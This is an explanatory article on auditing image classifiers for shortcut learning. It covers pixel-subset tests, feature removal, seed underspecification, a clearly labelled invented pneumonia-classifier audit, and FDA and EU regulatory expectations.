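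This result doesn't settle the argument, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. Warping is gentler than shuffling and may leave local shapes recognisable. Blurring also damages shape, reducing one of the two shape measurements to 57% of its original value. A different set of handcrafted measurements might give different estimates of the damage.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that these networks use both shape and texture, and that which one matters more depends on how researchers remove them. For an audit of how many features a model uses, this ranking matters less than whether the model still works without each feature. The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well with weaker texture or disrupted global shape, but badly without local shape.

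Training a network to use shape does not guarantee that it uses many genuine features either. Restyling images removes their original texture but leaves a watermark visible. Li and colleagues found that the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on the restyled images, compared with 40 for the ordinary network.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

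Keeping a small part of an image can reveal how little evidence a model needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets, meaning small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. For a set of pixels *K* and a confidence threshold τ, the condition is:

*f*(image with only *K* visible) ≥ τ

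The search starts with the full image and tries masking each remaining pixel, removes the one whose masking lowers the model's confidence least, and repeats. The last pixels left form the subset. For large images, the researchers used gradients to remove many pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, researchers kept 5% of each image, or about 51 pixels. A ResNet-20 trained on full images classified 92.5% of these fragments correctly, the same as for full images. Four people who saw such fragments got 19.2% right on average, although people recognise about 94% of the full images. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges, and for one picture of a pizza they mostly showed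 the plate and table.

These results show that a few pixels can be enough, but not that the network uses only those pixels when given the whole image. In the disease example, the tag alone is enough even when both genuine signs are present. An image may contain several separate subsets of pixels that are each enough, which would be a sign of redundancy. Masked images also differ from the training data.

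Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the fragments alone, and they reached almost the same accuracy on test fragments. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. This is probably true in part, since networks trained on random 5% fragments classified about half the images correctly. But the search chose each pixel to support the original network's prediction, so the positions of the pixels could themselves indicate that prediction. The new networks may have learned to use these positions, in which case their accuracy overstates how informative the pixels' colours are.

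Different networks needed different pixels. One ResNet-18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a copy trained from different starting weights reached only 25.8% on them. Combining several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction, presumably because the pixels had to include enough evidence for several networks at once. Randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels in training and testing had a similar effect. For ResNet-20, this lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 69.4% to 75.5%.

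### Two accurate classifiers that used different features

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) compares two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces. One is a ResNet-50 with 99.70% accuracy. The other is a vision transformer called SWAG, whose pretrained body was left unchanged, with 99.17% accuracy. The researchers chose SWAG because earlier work had reported that it resisted spurious cues.

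Their method, DETECT, changes one style coordinate at a time, as StylEx does. It keeps the coordinates that lower the network's score by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after each change, and judges whether the glasses changed or only something irrelevant, such as the eyebrows or the lighting. The result is:

relevance ratio = influential coordinates that change the glasses ÷ all influential coordinates

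The ratio was 0.65 for the ResNet and 0.41 for SWAG. The ResNet's irrelevant coordinates included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included face width and photo exposure. Both networks had near-perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference between them or the spurious cues in each.

The ratio measures how much of a model's sensitivity is relevant to the task, not how many genuine features it uses. Several coordinates might all change the frame of the glasses, which could count as one feature. The exact values are also uncertain, because the relevant and irrelevant coordinates add up to more than the number selected for each network, apparently because some were counted as both. To measure how many genuine features a network uses, an auditor would need to group the relevant coordinates into distinct features and test whether the network still recognised glasses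 when each feature was missing.

### Training a model to use the remaining evidence

Developers can use removal tests to broaden a model as well as to audit it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, give the example of a swan, which a model should recognise by its head, neck or wings. If the model relies only on the neck in a particular image, hiding the neck may change its answer to another bird, although people would still see a swan. The method turns such cases into training examples:

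1. Choose a competing class from those with the highest scores, such as another water bird.
2. Divide the image into regions, and add them one by one to the set to be hidden. At each step, choose the region that does most to shift the prediction towards the competing class while still supporting the correct class when shown alone.
3. Discard masks that remove too much of the object or barely affect the prediction.
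4. Fill the hidden regions with blurred or averaged colours, so that they do not introduce a new object.
5. Train the model on both versions of the image with the original label.

The combined loss is:

loss = loss on the original image + λ × loss on the altered image

The reported gains for a CLIP model are 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. We would expect a larger gain on unfamiliar styles if the model had learned to use more features. But accuracy can improve for other reasons, such as more varied training images, so it does not measure how many features the model uses.

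The method can also teach a model to rely on the background. When it hides a swan's neck, the wings and the water both remain visible, and the model can lower its training loss by using either. An auditor can check which one the model learned to use by hiding the neck and replacing the water in the same image, then repeating the test with the neck visible and the wings hidden.

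## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An audit's conclusion should be no stronger than the tests behind it. Auditors could report "We found no shortcuts" after erasing one hospital tag, or after months of searching with methods whose error rates they had measured. The four claims below are one way to arrange the evidence from weakest to strongest, not an established standard.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
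|---|---|---|
| Limited effect: a named cue has at most a stated effect | Edits that remove and insert the cue, placebo edits, and enough inputs for a narrow confidence interval | An effect clearly above the stated limit |
| Several features: several named genuine features each change the output | Experts' agreement that the features are genuine and distinct, and a separate edit for each | Clean edits that have no more effect than placebo edits |
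| Breadth: most predictions rest on more than one genuine feature | Removal of features singly and together, on a random sample of inputs | A single feature that supplies nearly all the evidence in at least half of the predictions |
| No hidden shortcut: no important unnamed shortcut remains | Open-ended searches of known power, and data from places with different habits of data collection | One confirmed shortcut that nobody had named |

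Auditors should report on each claim separately, because a model that meets the breadth claim can still fail the limited-effect claim. Before testing, they should also decide how small an effect must be to count as small and which shortcuts count as important. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a limit that the model has already met.

### Why nobody can prove that no shortcut remains

An auditor can edit a cue that has a name, but the claim that no hidden shortcut remains also covers cues that nobody has thought of. One confirmed shortcut refutes it, while no number of unsuccessful searches can prove it. An unsuccessful search only makes a hidden shortcut less probable. By how much depends on the search's power, which is the chance that it finds a shortcut when there is one:

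chance of a shortcut after a clean search = *p*(1 − power) ÷ [*p*(1 − power) + (1 − *p*)(1 − false-alarm rate)]

Here *p* is the chance, judged before the search, that the model has a shortcut. If *p* is 30% and a search with 90% power and a 10% false-alarm rate finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. With 68% power and the same false-alarm rate, it falls only to 13%. If the search flags models with and without a shortcut equally often, a clean result leaves the chance at 30%.

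### Measuring an audit's power with planted cues

Auditors can estimate power with the planted-cue calibration described earlier. If a colleague who doesn't know the cues finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. Even finding all 20 would leave a lower limit of 83%. When there are no misses in *n* models, the limit is:

lower limit = 0.025^(1 ÷ *n*)

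To raise it to 90%, the colleague would have to find the planted cue in 36 models out of 36.

The interval applies only to cues like the planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues detected tags and stripes fairly well when they knew what to look for, but not a blurred background. An audit calibrated on tags could therefore have 90% power for tags and almost none for blur. Results from twenty models with the same tag are also weak evidence about other printed marks. Planting several kinds of cue and reporting the power for each is more informative, although each estimate then comes from fewer models.

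The search should also be realistic. To confirm reliance on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on inputs that contain it, for the class it accompanies. Someone looking for an unknown cue can't follow that advice, so an auditor who gives the searcher a folder of tagged images will overestimate the search's power.

### The result belongs to the audited model

Two models trained with the same data and code can get the same test score but rely on different cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

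"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results from sets of models that differed only in their random seed. Across the ResNet-50 networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Ten models that graded retinal images diverged on images from a type of camera that was not in their training data, and ten skin-disease models varied in their accuracy on different skin types. Among BERT language models, a measure of reliance on a gender shortcut ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

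D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the wrong rule predicts the training labels best. If a hospital tag predicts the label better than the visible disease does, retraining will tend to produce a model that relies on the tag every time. If both predict it equally well, one seed may give a model that relies on the tag and another a model that relies on the disease. An auditor who finds a shortcut in one model can't tell whether it comes from underspecification or structural failure without auditing other models from the same pipeline.

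Keeping the seed fixed may not solve the problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites studies in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because some hardware computations are not exactly repeatable. Auditors should therefore identify the exact file of weights they tested, and repeat the main tests after any retraining or fine-tuning. To make a claim about the pipeline, they need to audit several of its models. If they audit five and all five pass, the formula above gives a lower limit of only 48% for the share of the pipeline's models that would pass.

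A test score cannot distinguish such models, so researchers use stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists the common kinds: comparing subgroups, testing on a different population, and checking how specific changes to the input affect the output. It also describes a method that compares feature attributions across models from the same pipeline. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally defines the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models.

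Seeds also complicate the claim that a correction has worked. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected figures from studies that had retrained medical-image classifiers, and found standard deviations in AUC from 0.002 to 0.024 across seeds. They add this variation to the usual uncertainty from a limited test set:

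variance of the difference = sampling variance + δ₁² + δ₂²

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two methods' standard deviations across seeds. If both are 0.01, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.014 even with an unlimited test set. If a developer then trains one corrected model and it scores 0.01 higher than the original, there is still about a 24% chance, by a normal approximation, that the correction brings no improvement on average across seeds. The seed figures come from datasets of a few hundred images, so Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in overall scores on larger test sets. They suspect that the problem is worse within subgroups, where auditors look for shortcuts.

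### An invented audit of a pneumonia classifier

In this invented example, a hospital group wants to use a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from two of its hospitals. The test set contains 2,000 new X-rays from the same hospitals, 400 of them with pneumonia. The classifier has an AUC of 0.91 and detects 336 of the 400 cases.

Before testing, the audit team sets three requirements. A named spurious cue may change the predicted probability by at most 3 percentage points on average, each genuine feature must change it by at least 3, and more than half of the predictions must depend on two or more genuine features. In each case, the whole 95% confidence interval must meet the requirement.

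The data inventory shows that bedside X-rays carry the printed word "PORTABLE", which appears on 240 of the 400 pneumonia images (60%) and 320 of the 1,600 others (20%). The classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases with the word and 75% of those without it. This looks like a shortcut, but bedside patients are often sicker, which could also explain the difference, so radiologists rate the severity of each case.

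| Pneumonia images | Severe cases detected | Mild cases detected | All cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "PORTABLE" | 184 of 192 (96%) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 216 of 240 (90%) |
| Without it | 46 of 48 (96%) | 74 of 112 (66%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

At equal severity, the gap almost disappears. The team then erases the word from 400 images, and the predicted probability of pneumonia falls by 3.0 points on average. Erasing the technician's initials, which are equally common in images with and without pneumonia, lowers it by 1.5 points. The word itself therefore accounts for the other 1.5 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.5). Inserting the word into other images has an effect of similar size. The claim that the effect is limited holds for the printed word but does not cover other signs of a bedside X-ray, such as the patient's position.

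Two radiologists name three signs of pneumonia as the genuine features. The team removes each sign wherever it appears in a random sample of 200 detected cases, then subtracts the effect of placebo edits from the effect of the removal.

| Feature removed | Images showing it | Average fall, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouding in the lung | 180 | 31 | 28 to 34 |
| Fluid around the lung | 110 | 12 | 9 to 15 |
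| Thickened airway walls | 70 | 7 | 4 to 10 |

All three meet the requirement, which supports the several-features claim.

**Breadth.** The team next removes the features in every combination and calculates Shapley values for each image. It counts a prediction as broad if at least two genuine features each supply 20% or more of the total contribution. At first, 120 of the 200 predictions qualify (60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%), so the breadth claim seems to hold.

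The radiologists then inspect the edited images. In 36 of the 120, the fluid touches the clouded area, and the editing tool erased both whenever the team tried to remove one. Clouding and fluid were the only features that qualified in those images, so the test cannot show that they contributed separately. Without these images, 84 of the 200 predictions (42%) qualify, with an interval from 35% to 49%.

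The team has to withdraw the claim that most predictions rest on more than one genuine feature. That claim could still be true, because a better editing tool might show that some of the 36 predictions use both features. The team can keep the claim that the model uses several genuine features, because with the 36 images excluded, removing fluid still lowers the probability by 10 points (6 to 14), and removing clouding lowers it by 30 (27 to 33).

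**Hidden shortcuts.** Finally, the team trains 20 models with planted printed marks or borders and 20 normal ones. A colleague who doesn't know which is which flags 18 of the planted models and two of the normal ones, then finds no further cue in the audited classifier. If the team had estimated a 30% chance of another shortcut of this kind, it should now lower that estimate to about 5%. None of the planted cues resembled a patient's position, so this test doesn't settle whether the classifier relies on position.

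The team can report that, for these weights and these two hospitals, the printed word has a small average effect and three genuine features each change the output. It can also show that the model relies on more than one genuine feature in 42% of the sampled detections.

### What the skin-cancer audit supports

The dermatology audit by DeGrave and colleagues gives strong evidence for some of these claims and little for others. It supports a limited-effect claim for colour balance, because the largest change in output was 0.17 across the five classifiers and the range of colour shifts tested. A change of that size could still alter a diagnosis near the decision threshold, and the effect on a single image could be larger, since the figure summarises thousands of images. The audit gives no such limit for the effects of hair, skin grooves or brown spots.

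The evidence partly supports the claim that the classifier uses several genuine features. The altered images often differed in established signs of melanoma, but they usually differed in other ways too. Some of the genuine signs therefore probably had an effect of their own, but the evidence doesn't measure the effect of any one sign.

The breadth claim remains untested because the researchers did not remove the genuine signs both one at a time and together. The audit also does not support the claim that no hidden shortcut remains. It uncovered several doubtful cues that earlier work had not reported, which is a reason to expect more. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers may overlook patterns peculiar to AI, and that the study provides little evidence about features that were rare in its images, such as patches.

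### What regulators and guidelines ask for

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses spurious cues, such as training images in which every diseased case comes from the same instrument or includes a ruler. The FDA asks developers to describe the clinical sites, equipment and patients behind their data, and to keep the test data away from the people who build the model. It generally recommends that test data come from sites that developers did not use for training.

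These requests mostly concern the data, and a developer could answer them without adding or removing a cue. The guidance is also non-binding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

In Europe, the AI Act is the main source of such duties. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes it as requiring rigorous testing and monitoring for bias in high-risk systems, and presents this as a reason to look for shortcuts. Testing for bias overlaps only partly with looking for shortcuts, because a comparison of patient groups can expose a shortcut that harms one group but could miss one that makes the model equally unreliable for everyone.

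Public documents show little of what developers have tested. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 public FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and analysed 519 of them in detail. They looked for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They found evidence of robustness in 57.6% of the 519 summaries, of validation across different sites, devices or datasets in 33.5%, and of explainability in 3.5%. No summary covered all six principles.

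The true rates are probably lower, because Salih and colleagues excluded the other 586 summaries for lacking relevant evidence. With those included, about 16% of summaries reported validation across sites, devices or datasets. However, a developer may have run a test and left it out of the public summary. The robustness evidence was also of limited use for finding shortcuts, since much of it concerned whether a device gives the same result twice, and a model that relies on a hospital tag would pass that test.

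Research on surgical video offers a more specific checklist. For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted 92 experts over several rounds to catalogue common mistakes. For spurious correlations, they recommend asking clinicians to flag implausible causes, varying suspected cues within every class, checking how recorded attributes relate to the labels, and changing suspected cues under controlled conditions. Unlike the FDA's requests about data, this list includes a direct test of reliance. An auditor would still have to choose the placebo edits, the sample size and the largest acceptable effect.

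### Are good results at many hospitals enough?

Some people would skip most of this work and test the model at many independent hospitals instead. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show they work. Explanation methods also miss shortcuts and raise false alarms, whereas accuracy at a new hospital directly measures what patients will get. Such tests catch serious failures. Reinke and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that did much worse under independent external validation than in its developer's internal validation.

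However, independent hospitals can share a spurious cue. The FDA warns that spurious correlations may be especially hard to identify when the same confounders appear in the development and validation data. Testing at more hospitals helps only if their practices differ. Suppose a cue predicts the disease at half of all hospitals. The chance that ten randomly chosen hospitals all share it is about 0.1%. If it predicts the disease at 90% of hospitals, the chance is about 35%. Testing at ten sites therefore protects well against a local tag but poorly against a widespread practice, such as taking bedside X-rays of the sickest patients.

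A cue that works everywhere can still harm patients, even if it may not hurt average accuracy as long as medical practice stays the same. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains may miss untreated patients. High accuracy in external tests at many sites can hide this failure if most of the test images show treated patients.

Results from many sites are the best evidence of how a model will perform at similar hospitals, but they are not enough to show that it avoids shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues suggest using an audit like theirs to find faults before paying for a large multi-site evaluation, so the two methods complement each other.

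The choice of sites can also make external testing more informative. Drenkow and colleagues designed G-AUDIT for test data as well as training data, so an auditor can measure how well each recorded cue predicts the label at every candidate hospital. For the invented pneumonia classifier, the most useful addition would be a hospital that takes bedside X-rays of all its inpatients, however ill they are. Good performance there would be evidence that the classifier does not rely on the patient's position. Adding ten more hospitals that reserve bedside X-rays for the sickest patients would provide almost no evidence on that point.
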